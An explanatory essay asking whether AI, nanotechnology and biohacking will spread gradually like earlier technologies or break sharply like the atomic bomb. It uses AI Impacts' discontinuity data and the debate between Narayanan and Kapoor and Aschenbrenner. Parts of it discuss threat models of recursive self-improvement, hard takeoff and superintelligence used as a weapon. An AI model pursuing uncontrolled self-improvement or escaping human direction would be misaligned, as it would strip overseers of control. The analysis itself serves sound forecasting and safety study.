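# Will AI, nanotechnology and biohacking be absorbed into ordinary economic life? The argument and the contrast with the atomic bomb

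## What is meant by absorption and by a sharp break

New technologies usually arrive as products, jobs, regulations and irritations, and people get used to them. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI), nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and biohacking (biology practised outside established institutions) will be absorbed in this way. Absorption means that a technology's effects arrive through existing markets, firms and laws, slowly enough for these to adjust. A sharp break is a change too large and fast for existing institutions to adjust to while it happens. The usual example is the atomic bomb, which changed world politics within weeks of its first test in July 1945.

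Bruce Sterling, an American science-fiction writer and technology journalist, thought that people had got used even to the atomic bomb. Sterling (2004), in *The Singularity*, a talk in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, attacked the prediction that technology will soon accelerate beyond human control. He looked for similar events in history and found three candidates: the bomb, LSD and computer viruses. LSD felt world-changing to those who took it, but by 2004 it had mostly gone. Viruses multiplied exponentially, but only on computer networks. The bomb was sudden and world-changing, and for a while it even inspired hope, yet it had "blended in with other tools and problems". This quotation comes from Brand (2004), *Bruce Sterling*, a summary of the talk that Stewart Brand wrote for the foundation three days later, so the wording may be his rather than Sterling's.

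Sterling accepted that the atomic bomb arrived suddenly, and his point was about the decades that followed. A technology can cause a sharp break first and be absorbed later, but the later absorption does little to help the people who live through the break.

### The singularity, and the alternative to it

The idea Sterling attacked began as a mathematician's metaphor. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician who had worked on both the bomb and early computers, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technical progress, which seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point where a function has no limit, not even infinity. In any neighbourhood of that point, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value.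 The metaphor therefore describes a failure of prediction and does not require anything to grow without bound.

Von Neumann's own worry was about institutions. *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) described a "rapidly maturing crisis", which he blamed on a world too small and too poorly organised for its technology. Such a crisis would be a sharp break even without superhuman machines. Ulam also recorded that von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely soon after 1945. A single escape is weak evidence of how likely the calamity was, and the same caution applies to Sterling's remark about the bomb.

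Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, moved the argument from technology in general to intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems speed up the research that produces their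 successors.

Vinge assumed that each round would take less time than the one before, which makes a large difference to the outcome. Suppose the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as its predecessor. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which stays under four years however many rounds there are. If every round instead takes two years, because the problems get harder as fast as the designers get cleverer, progress is steady and there is no explosion. Good's argument shows that improvements could lead to further improvements, but not which of these two cases holds.

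Vinge also did not insist on a particular speed. In a later set of slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still argue about, from a hard takeoff, which might last under 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but not about a hard one. He also wrote that nothing has to become infinite in a singularity. This partly answers one of Sterling's jokes, that people who leave "intelligence" undefined find it easy to divide by zero, but it doesn't address the complaint about the missing definition.

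Vinge also considered a future without superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that the world would then get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Engineers would fail to automate their increasingly complex design work, hardware would stop improving, and machines would become very powerful without ever "waking up". This would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969. The 2005 slides describe this outcome with a half-joking law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this law, if hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by the same modest amount every two years.

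In 2004, Sterling took up the glut as a good description of his own age. But a glut that nobody properly absorbs differs from absorption as defined above. The riches arrive through markets, while law and habit never catch up, so society has a permanent backlog of things it has not dealt with. Rejecting the singularity therefore does not show that institutions will cope.

In a short piece for Edge (2013), an online magazine, Sterling went further. Hardware was not running away, he wrote, machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and Google, as a commercial firm, would never finance the end of the human era: "A Singularity has no business model." The commercial argument has aged badly. By September 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are themselves sceptical of superintelligence, could write in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology of companies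 "racing to build AGI or superintelligence" as a familiar strategy, one that the companies were only reluctantly giving up in favour of building products. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.)

### Melodrama, policy and the ordinary day

Sterling's more useful contribution is a method of separating the melodrama, the policy issue and the everyday likelihood for each worrying technology. In *On Radical Evolution*, the closing speech at a conference of ethnographers who work with businesses, Sterling (2011) applied it to a list from the writer Joel Garreau: genetics, robotics, information and nanotechnology.

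Robots illustrate the difference between melodrama, policy issues and everyday likelihood. The melodrama is the android husband who turns out to be a machine; Sterling said that eighty years of talk about androids had produced only staged puppets. The policy issues are unemployment and drones, and the arguments about both were well under way. To find the everyday likelihood, he started from an engineering constraint. A robot that has to see and move about needs more computing power than it can carry, which is why most robots were arms repeating a few dull or dangerous motions. Moving the computing to a distant data centre eases the constraint. The result is a robot vacuum cleaner, controlled by Google's cloud, that remembers where everything is, finds lost shoes and catches the occasional rat. It is cheap or free, and its owner does not know why or much care, although a company now has a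 robot in the house.

He did not think this was trivial. Such a machine could free up time for people who do housework and open a gap between households with and without robots. He expected change to come as hairline cracks in the human condition, not as a "sudden blinding tsunami".

The method requires a forecaster to name a buyer and a price, and many predictions fail at that point. Its weakness is that anything that sounds like fiction is put in the melodrama column and dismissed. In 1938, a single bomb that could destroy a city would have been put there. In 2011, Sterling listed artificial intelligence as the melodrama of information technology. In *State of the World 2026* (2026), his online conversation with Lebkowsky, he admitted that he "didn't anticipate at all" a world with floods of "people-like" digital entities that hear, talk, translate and make jokes. These entities did arrive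 as apps and subscriptions, much as the everyday column would suggest. A forecaster can easily be right about how a technology will arrive and wrong about what it will be able to do, as Sterling was.

### General-purpose technologies and how they spread

Economists call a technology that ends up in nearly everything a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) set three criteria, which Jovanovic and Rousseau later restated in plain terms: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes other things easier to invent. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, as well as the factory system and the discipline of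 chemical engineering, which are not machines.

Improving a technology encourages new inventions that use it, and those inventions encourage further improvement. A cheaper electric motor makes it profitable to design a new machine tool around it, and each new machine tool gives motor makers more customers to improve their motors for. This loop can make a whole economy grow, but it depends on the decisions of thousands of separate firms, each of which has to spend money before it sees a return. The atomic bomb has no such loop, because it has one main use and its customers are a handful of governments.

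Artificial intelligence is software that does things for which people need thought, such as translating, planning or writing programs. Most of the present dispute concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce language and code, and agents, which use these models to carry out tasks over many steps. Nanotechnology is making materials and devices with features roughly between one and a hundred nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. The term also covers molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines. Some enthusiasts expected molecular manufacturing to set off a singularity of its own, according to Brand's 1999 book chapter *The Singularity*. Biohacking is biological experimentation outside established institutions, whether in community laboratories or by people who treat themselves. It uses tools from synthetic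 biology, which applies engineering methods to design and build genes, cells and organisms.

AI has the best claim of the three to be a general-purpose technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat it like earlier ones. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) also classes AI as general-purpose, but says that earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort, while AI increasingly replaces cognitive work. That matters for how fast AI is absorbed, because working out what to do with a new technology is cognitive work too.

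The vocabulary for how a technology spreads predates the economic work on the subject. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traced it to a dispute among anthropologists about why distant peoples had similar tools and customs. Some held that human minds everywhere invent the same things, others that inventions are rare and spread from one people to another. From the 1920s anthropologists and sociologists increasingly combined the two ideas into a sequence, invention followed by diffusion, and economists developed their own versions from the late 1940s. Present usage adds innovation between the two stages. Invention is a new method, innovation is the products built on it, and diffusion is the spread of their use through society. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal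 research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms is diffusion.

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski maintained that mere diffusion never takes place, because people who take over a foreign tool always readapt it. Godin quotes a 1954 report on contact between cultures, according to which borrowing is not a "passive or colorless absorption"; borrowers select some things, refuse others and rebuild what they take. The corresponding idea in economics is complementary investment, meaning the redesign, training, equipment and rules that a user needs before a technology pays off.

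Narayanan and Kapoor build their case on these stages. They divide diffusion further, into early adoption and a slower adaptation of organisations and laws. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates early adoption with individuals who use AI to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect slow effects even if the models keep improving rapidly, and they say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them. Their position is easier to defend than Sterling's in 2013, which depended on the capability failing to appear, but it is also harder to test, since only evidence from the later stages can refute it.

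### Four things that can be sudden

People who disagree about whether a technology is sudden are often talking about different things. They may mean its capability, as when a machine does something this year that no machine could do last year. They may mean its use, measured in users or, better, in hours. They may mean its effect on output and jobs, which appears in productivity, wages and employment. Or they may mean its effect on power and safety, including who can coerce or harm whom.

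These need not happen in order. The atomic bomb was a new capability that changed the balance of power after one country had used it twice, with hardly any effect on civilian output. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI, like its benefits, appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Hiroshima technically fits that rule, but it also shows that very little deployment may be enough. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore good evidence about output and jobs, but much weaker evidence about power and safety.

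Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has been sudden in one of these senses and slower in another. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison: 40% of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, against 20% within three years for the personal computer. That is very fast by head count, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the count leaves out hours of use, so a person who asks for a recipe once a month counts as much as a programmer who works with a model all day. A lawyer can open an account in a minute, but the effect on the firm's output will be small until the firm decides what client material may go into it, who is responsible for a false citation, and what to charge for an hour's work that now takes ten minutes.

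oliviahelens grants that the effects may be gradual at first and denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is a fair one, because a process that speeds up also begins slowly, and in its early years the two look much alike.

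## How far the atomic bomb departed from earlier explosives

The atomic bomb's suddenness is easiest to measure in explosive power. Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that gives the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive, so TNT scores 1. In the eleven centuries from gunpowder to the Second World War, chemists raised the best score from about 0.5 to just under 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, scored about 4,500.

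### Energy in molecules and energy in nuclei

When TNT explodes, its molecules break up and their atoms recombine into more stable molecules, such as nitrogen and water. Only the loosely held outer electrons change their arrangement. By convention, a gram of TNT releases 4,184 joules, or about 10 electronvolts per molecule (an electronvolt is a very small unit of energy used for single particles).

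Fission rearranges the nucleus instead. A nucleus of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, contains 235 protons and neutrons. The force that binds them is far stronger than anything in chemistry, but it acts only between close neighbours, while the protons repel one another across the whole nucleus. Very large nuclei are therefore less tightly bound (about 7.6 million electronvolts per particle) than medium-sized ones (about 8.5 million). When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus into two medium-sized pieces, the reaction releases nearly a million electronvolts per particle, or about 200 million for the whole nucleus.

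Fission of a uranium-235 atom releases about 200 million electron volts, against about 10 for the explosion of a TNT molecule, a ratio of 20 million. The atom and the molecule weigh almost the same, 235 atomic mass units against 227, so the ratio per kilogram is close to the ratio per particle. A kilogram of uranium-235 should match 20 million kilograms of TNT, or 20 kilotons. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) describes the lectures of April 1943 in which the physicist Robert Serber gave this figure to the newly arrived bomb designers.

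No bomb releases all of that energy. The core heats up and expands as the reaction runs, and an expansion of about a centimetre can be enough to stop it. The Hiroshima bomb fissioned only about 2% of its uranium, according to Reed. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues put Fat Man's yield at 21 kilotons, give or take 2, in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*. That yield comes from splitting roughly one kilogram of nuclei, but the whole weapon weighed about 4.67 tonnes, most of it conventional explosive, metal shells and casing. Dividing the yield, equivalent to 21,000 tonnes of TNT, by the weapon's weight of 4.67 tonnes gives the factor of 4,500.

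### Turning the jump into years

The usual estimate is that the atomic bomb advanced explosives by about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), a case study by a research group that looks for evidence about AI in the history of other technologies. A jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate, is called a discontinuity.

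The old rate depends on two endpoints. The first is gunpowder, with a factor of 0.5 in the year 800, and the second is hexanitrobenzene, with 1.85 in 1942. If effectiveness grew by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate r over those 1,142 years is

r = ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 = 0.0011457

or a little over 0.11% a year, which means a doubling about every 605 years. Going from 1.85 to 4,500 is a factor of 2,432. At the old rate this takes

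ln(2,432) / 0.0011457 = 6,805 years.

Three years really did pass between 1942 and 1945, so the discontinuity is 6,802 years.

Katja Grace, the main researcher on the case, had earlier estimated that the bomb represented about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings in the 1,100 years before the bomb, then more than eleven at once. At 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would take 6,050 years. The true figure is higher because this calculation rounds the first count up to two and the second down to eleven.

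The endpoints are less certain than the figure of 6,802 years suggests. Hexanitrobenzene was hardly a practical explosive in 1942. German chemists proposed a way to make it during the war, but it is sensitive to light and, as of 2021, no production explosive used it. Replacing it with PETN, a common military explosive with a factor of 1.66, raises the answer to about 7,500 years. Published tables also differ slightly on the factors, and no explosive has a single factor because the ranking changes with the job, such as cutting steel or producing a blast wave in air. These uncertainties don't matter much because the calculation uses logarithms. A 10% error in Fat Man's yield, for example, moves the result by only about 80 years.

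A more serious question is what to weigh. AI Impacts used the mass of the whole nuclear bomb but only the filling of the conventional ones, and noted that this modestly understates the jump. Grand Slam, the heaviest British bomb of the war, had a factor of only about 0.66 when weighed whole, so Fat Man was about 6,800 times as powerful per kilogram. Counting only Fat Man's six kilograms of plutonium would give a factor of 3.5 million and a jump of some 12,600 years, but this overstates the change because the plutonium could not have exploded without the rest of the bomb.

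The estimate depends most on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts reports that a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, would still give over three thousand years. That figure presumably comes from the exponential trend without gunpowder, because the linear trend gives a far longer time. On the same endpoints, the factor rose by 1.35 in 1,142 years, or about 0.0012 a year, and at that rate a rise of 4,498 takes 3.8 million years. Since the estimates range from three thousand years to nearly four million, we can conclude little from them except that the old trend would never have produced anything like the bomb on a human timescale.

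### The price of a ton of explosion

The results for cost are quite different. AI Impacts also estimated the cost, in 2014 dollars, of an explosion equal to a ton of TNT. The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist, and the average cost spreads the cost of the whole project over all the bombs built so far.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Where the figure comes from |
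|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 | 10 cents a pound, adjusted for its weaker explosion |
| TNT | $10,500 | 44 cents a pound |
| First atomic bombs, marginal | $16,800 | $25 million at the time ($335 million in 2014 money) for 20 kilotons |
| First atomic bombs, average | $111,000 | $20 billion for nine bombs by 1946 |
| US programme planned in 2013 | $400 | $60 billion for 3,000 weapons of 50 kilotons |

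The first atomic bombs were, if anything, slightly more expensive than earlier explosives for the same explosive power, and much more expensive if the cost of the factories is included. Nuclear explosions became cheap over the following decades.

These figures are rough. The $25 million comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what his bomb had cost. AI Impacts dates the TNT price to 1920 but took it from congressional hearings on a 1918 bill. American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so the TNT figure should probably be nearer $14,000. It also excludes the casing and fuse. The $400 is also rough, because some of the planned weapons may have been refurbished old ones, and at least one design was deliberately weaker than the bomb it replaced. There is no long series of explosive prices,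 so nobody can calculate how many years of earlier progress any jump would equal. I would not rely on TNT being cheaper than the first bombs, but I see no sign in the data of a thousandfold improvement in cost.

The two results are consistent because the cost of a ton of explosive yield is proportional to a weapon's price per kilogram divided by its relative effectiveness. Fat Man cost about $72,000 a kilogram and TNT about $11.50. Per kilogram, the bomb was about 6,000 times more expensive and 4,500 times more powerful, so a ton of yield cost a similar amount with either. Most of the money for the bomb went into building factories and producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

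New technologies can generally be expected to start near the price of old ones, because buyers ignore a method that costs far more for the same result and adopt it at about the point where improvements make it worth the money. For this reason, AI Impacts points out, some theories of continuous progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in explosive power per kilogram. But this process had little time to affect the bomb's price. Physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, and a government at war would probably have paid a good deal more, so the near-equality in price may be partly luck.

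A critic can object that this lets people choose the measure that suits their conclusion, such as energy per kilogram to show that the bomb was a leap, or dollars per ton to show that progress was smooth. With enough measures, every invention is smooth on at least one of them, so the claim that progress is usually smooth can never be wrong. This objection is sound when the measure is chosen after the fact, but weaker when the measure follows from what the users needed.

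In 1945 an explosive had to be carried to its target by aircraft. Delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights by fully loaded B-29 bombers, and a price per ton of explosive leaves out the aircraft and their crews. Energy per kilogram is a better measure, but it overstates the bomb's advantage. The area that a blast wrecks grows only as about the two-thirds power of its energy, so one explosion of 20,000 tons flattens about as much ground as 740 separate charges of one ton. Measured by the area it could flatten, Fat Man was equivalent to about 160 times its weight in TNT. This is much less than the 4,500 times given by energy per kilogram, but far more than the factor of four by which chemists had improved on gunpowder in over a thousand years.

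Civilian buyers mostly care about price. A factory owner would have had no reason to rush to buy a motor that was 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram but 6,000 times as expensive per kilogram, because each unit of power would have cost more.

### The energy gap and the critical mass

People who expect AI to advance abruptly, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sometimes compare it to the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this comparison conflates two kinds of suddenness. One is the jump in the power of explosives between 1942 and 1945, and the other, which the AI analogy uses, is the sudden change inside a single lump of uranium.

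Each fission releases two or three neutrons, which may split further nuclei or escape through the surface. In a small lump, most neutrons escape, each fission leads to fewer than one more on average, and the reaction dies out. Adding uranium makes little visible difference until the lump reaches its critical mass, about 52 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. Beyond that point, each fission leads to more than one other on average, and the reaction grows. Each generation of fissions takes about ten billionths of a second, so eighty doublings, which would split about half the nuclei in a kilogram, take less than a millionth of a second. In the analogy, the critical mass is the level of intelligence at which recursive self-improvement starts to happen faster than people can react.

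Grace points out that the chain reaction does not explain why nuclear weapons were so much stronger than chemical ones, since older explosives also worked by chain reactions. The jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources with very different scales and nothing in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

She also argues that the critical mass can explain only a tiny part of the historical jump, even though it might have ruled out small, feeble nuclear weapons that would have filled the gap. Nobody knew concentrated uranium mattered until the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had grown steadily stronger over those seven years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

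This seems right about the size of the jump, but the two kinds of suddenness were more closely connected than it suggests. Physicists had known since the early 1900s that radium holds enormous energy for its weight, but it releases that energy over many centuries, and nobody could speed it up. The bomb was so powerful because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, but it became possible only when physicists found that a chain reaction could release that energy quickly.

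Whether an AI system has something like a critical mass depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size. This is the unproved step in Good's intelligence explosion, and the history of gunpowder and TNT is no evidence for or against it. The other reasons Grace lists for expecting fast progress in AI don't depend on the bomb. For example, a new algorithm can be put to use without building a factory.

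### How often technologies jump

If discontinuities like the bomb's were common, we would need no special argument to expect one from AI. AI Impacts spent several years looking for others. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, leaving out those nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

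AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. It reports 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, which Grace (2020) describes in a summary of the project.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Increase over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
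| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 4.8 times |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 5 to 6 times |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 times |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 times |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 | 2.5 times |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4 times |
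| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 | 1.9 times |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Relative effectiveness | 6,800 | 2,400 times |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 | 35 times |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 2.7 times |

Measured in years, the bomb comes second to a pyramid. This measure gives higher figures when earlier progress was slow, and the height of buildings had hardly changed for thousands of years before Djoser. In the last column, the bomb's increase is about thirty times the next largest.

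Four of the ten events concern crossing the Atlantic, where a jump can appear when a technology passes a threshold that the record of crossings doesn't show. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement entered that record at once. Anyone following the speed and range of aircraft could have seen this coming. The record of explosives gave no such warning of the atomic bomb. The useful evidence was in the masses of atomic nuclei, from which physicists could calculate the energy of fission as soon as they knew that it happened.

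Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its job. The 16 trends in product features accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps and 32 of the 39 large ones. Six trends in overall product performance accounted for two jumps, neither large. The telegraph shows how this can happen. The first cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. When AI Impacts measured telecommunications by capacity multiplied by distance, it found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

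A jump is also a poor guide to a technology's importance. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size but lost money for years. Penicillin was important, yet it produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. Each trend averaged about one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, a single measure of AI would have about a 2% chance of a jump over twenty years. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The yearly rate could still be too low for modern technologies, since some trends include long ancient periods with very few data points. Only two trends were about AI, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition around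 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, although the image-recognition trend had only two earlier years to compare with.

The 2% applies to one measure chosen in advance. AI researchers use hundreds of measures, and some will probably jump even if most progress is smooth, so a jump on one test is weak evidence of a sharp break.

A jump often marks the start of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She cautioned that this was a quick observation and needed checking, but explosives fit the pattern. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons had a relative effectiveness factor of about 5 million, more than a thousand times that of Fat Man.

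## Why the bomb took effect at once, and how states lived with it afterwards

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August. The delay was short because of preparation and secrecy, not because one bomb could wreck a city. New products usually need years to find buyers, trained users and a settled place in the law. The American government had either arranged these things before the test or kept the bomb secret from the people who might have insisted on them.

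### One buyer, with the aircraft already built

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, produced two types of working weapon in three years. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina attribute this to circumstances that rarely coincide. Physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the project began, so most of what remained was engineering. The project had a narrow aim, which was to make enough uranium-235 or plutonium and bring it together fast enough to explode. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States, where a wartime government could gather them in secret laboratories. The government spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 money, and few people wanted to economise while Germany might be building a bomb too.

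That explains why the bomb was developed quickly. It was also used quickly because the government that paid for it owned it and was fighting a war in which it could drop it, so nobody had to find a customer or agree a price.

The test also showed everyone at the project that the bomb worked. A detailed report of its power reached President Truman on 21 July, and the order to use the bomb went out on 25 July. Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* (2025), a study from Japan's defence research institute, points out that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved this order, and that Truman issued none of his own. He left an existing plan in place. Someone would have had to act to prevent the bombing, whereas most new technologies have no effect until someone acts to use them.

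Secrecy kept most of the people who might have objected from knowing about the project. Congress did not know about it, and neither did Truman while he was vice-president. A group of physicists in Chicago did know, and in the Franck Report of June 1945 they urged the government not to use the bomb in war. They predicted an arms race and great difficulty in controlling the weapon internationally. Their predictions were largely right, but the report did not influence the decision to use the bomb.

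Delivering the bomb required a long-range bomber and a base within reach of Japan. The bomber was the B-29, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. American forces captured the Mariana Islands in the summer of 1944 and were flying B-29s from them by November. Engineers then modified a few of the aircraft, and a unit of fewer than two thousand people trained to use them. The bomb therefore needed a great deal of complementary investment, but the US government had already made most of it to drop ordinary bombs, and the bomb's effect didn't depend on anyone in Hiroshima adopting new technology.

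The bomb seemed sudden to the public, who learned of the invention, the product and its use on the same day, but the American government had been slow to develop it. The government set up a committee on uranium in 1939, the year after the discovery of fission, and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay. It ignored a favourable British report for much of 1941 and began a full-scale effort only that December.

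### Whether AGI would be a similar milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan treat the bomb as an "anti-analogy" for AGI in a 2025 essay for AI Snake Oil, as their newsletter was then named. They argue that building the bomb was a sensible milestone because it had two properties they expect AGI to lack. It was observable, since nobody can doubt an explosion, and its impact was immediate, since it helped to end the war quickly and then reshaped world politics.

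They examine the ways people define AGI and find that none can be used to tell when it has been reached. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but nobody can check this until firms use the systems throughout the economy. Definitions based on inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, are hard to apply because it is difficult to see what happens inside the system. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to train for the tests. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some well-known commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw only a small improvement.

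On impact, they rely on their general argument that diffusion takes decades. They also doubt that one country could keep AGI to itself. They note that hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI, mostly in private firms, and they estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power, meaning what its surroundings allow it to affect, and argue that people decide how much power to give it.

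The argument about observability is convincing for AGI as a label, but a government can notice that a system is able to break into an enemy's power stations without deciding whether it is AGI. The argument about impact is strongest for the civilian economy. Kapoor and Narayanan set military AI aside in a footnote, although the bomb's impact was sudden because of its military use. They also allow that recursive self-improvement might bring some discontinuities in impact, even if wider diffusion stayed slow.

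Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be "more like nukes than the internet". In his account, a few people see the danger early, as the physicist Leo Szilard did with fission, and officials ignore them. Then AI results accumulate, perhaps including a frightening demonstration such as a program that helps novices make biological weapons, and opinion in Washington changes within months. He thinks the government will step in because a lead of a few months might decide a war, start-ups cannot keep secrets from foreign spies, and no democracy would leave such a weapon to a chief executive. By 2027 or 2028, in this account, a government project is under way, possibly through contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing.

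Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence would have civilian uses, but he thinks they would come after the military ones. Nuclear power stations likewise followed the bomb, and the Boeing 707 airliner followed Boeing's bombers.

In this argument, the state replaces the millions of ordinary buyers on whom Kapoor and Narayanan rely. A single military customer with money and a sense of emergency can skip much of the usual process of adoption, but only if the technology is a weapon more or less as delivered. Every modern army needs electricity, but no state needed a secret project to monopolise it. Armed forces buy power from ordinary suppliers and keep secret only what they build with it. Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is the better comparison for AI, because it grew piecemeal, began in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

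Superintelligence could take effect at once, as the bomb did, if it could design and carry out a military campaign on its own. But if officers had to connect it to their own data, weapons and chain of command, they would face many of the delays that a law firm faces when it adopts AI. At the end of 2026 the leading AI laboratories were still commercial companies, though Aschenbrenner's forecast covers another two years.

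### Tokyo and Hiroshima

Both sides of this argument assume that the bomb had an immediate effect. The obvious test is to compare the bomb with the raids American bombers were already making. On the night of 9 March 1945, more than 330 B-29s set fire to the most crowded part of Tokyo. In the table, the area and tonnage figures come mostly from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey of 1946, and the deaths and populations from Wellerstein's *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (2014).

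| | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Hiroshima, 6 August | Nagasaki, 9 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 1,667 tons, mostly incendiary | One, equal to 15,000 tons of TNT | One, equal to 21,000 tons of TNT |
| Area destroyed | 15 square miles | Over 4 square miles | Under 2 square miles |
| Deaths | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 90,000 to 160,000 | 39,000 to 80,000 |
| People living there | 1.5 million in the target area | About 345,000 | About 260,000 |
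| Share killed | Up to 7% | 26% to 46% | 15% to 30% |

The atomic bomb had not yet sharply increased the total destruction the United States could cause. Of the three attacks, the fire raid on Tokyo destroyed the largest area. The Survey calculated that 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, fewer aircraft than flew to Tokyo, could have done the same damage as the Hiroshima bomb. By that estimate, the 42,700 tons American planes dropped on Japan in July 1945 were enough for about twenty Hiroshimas, although many of the cities had already burned. The United States expected to make only about three atomic bombs a month that autumn.

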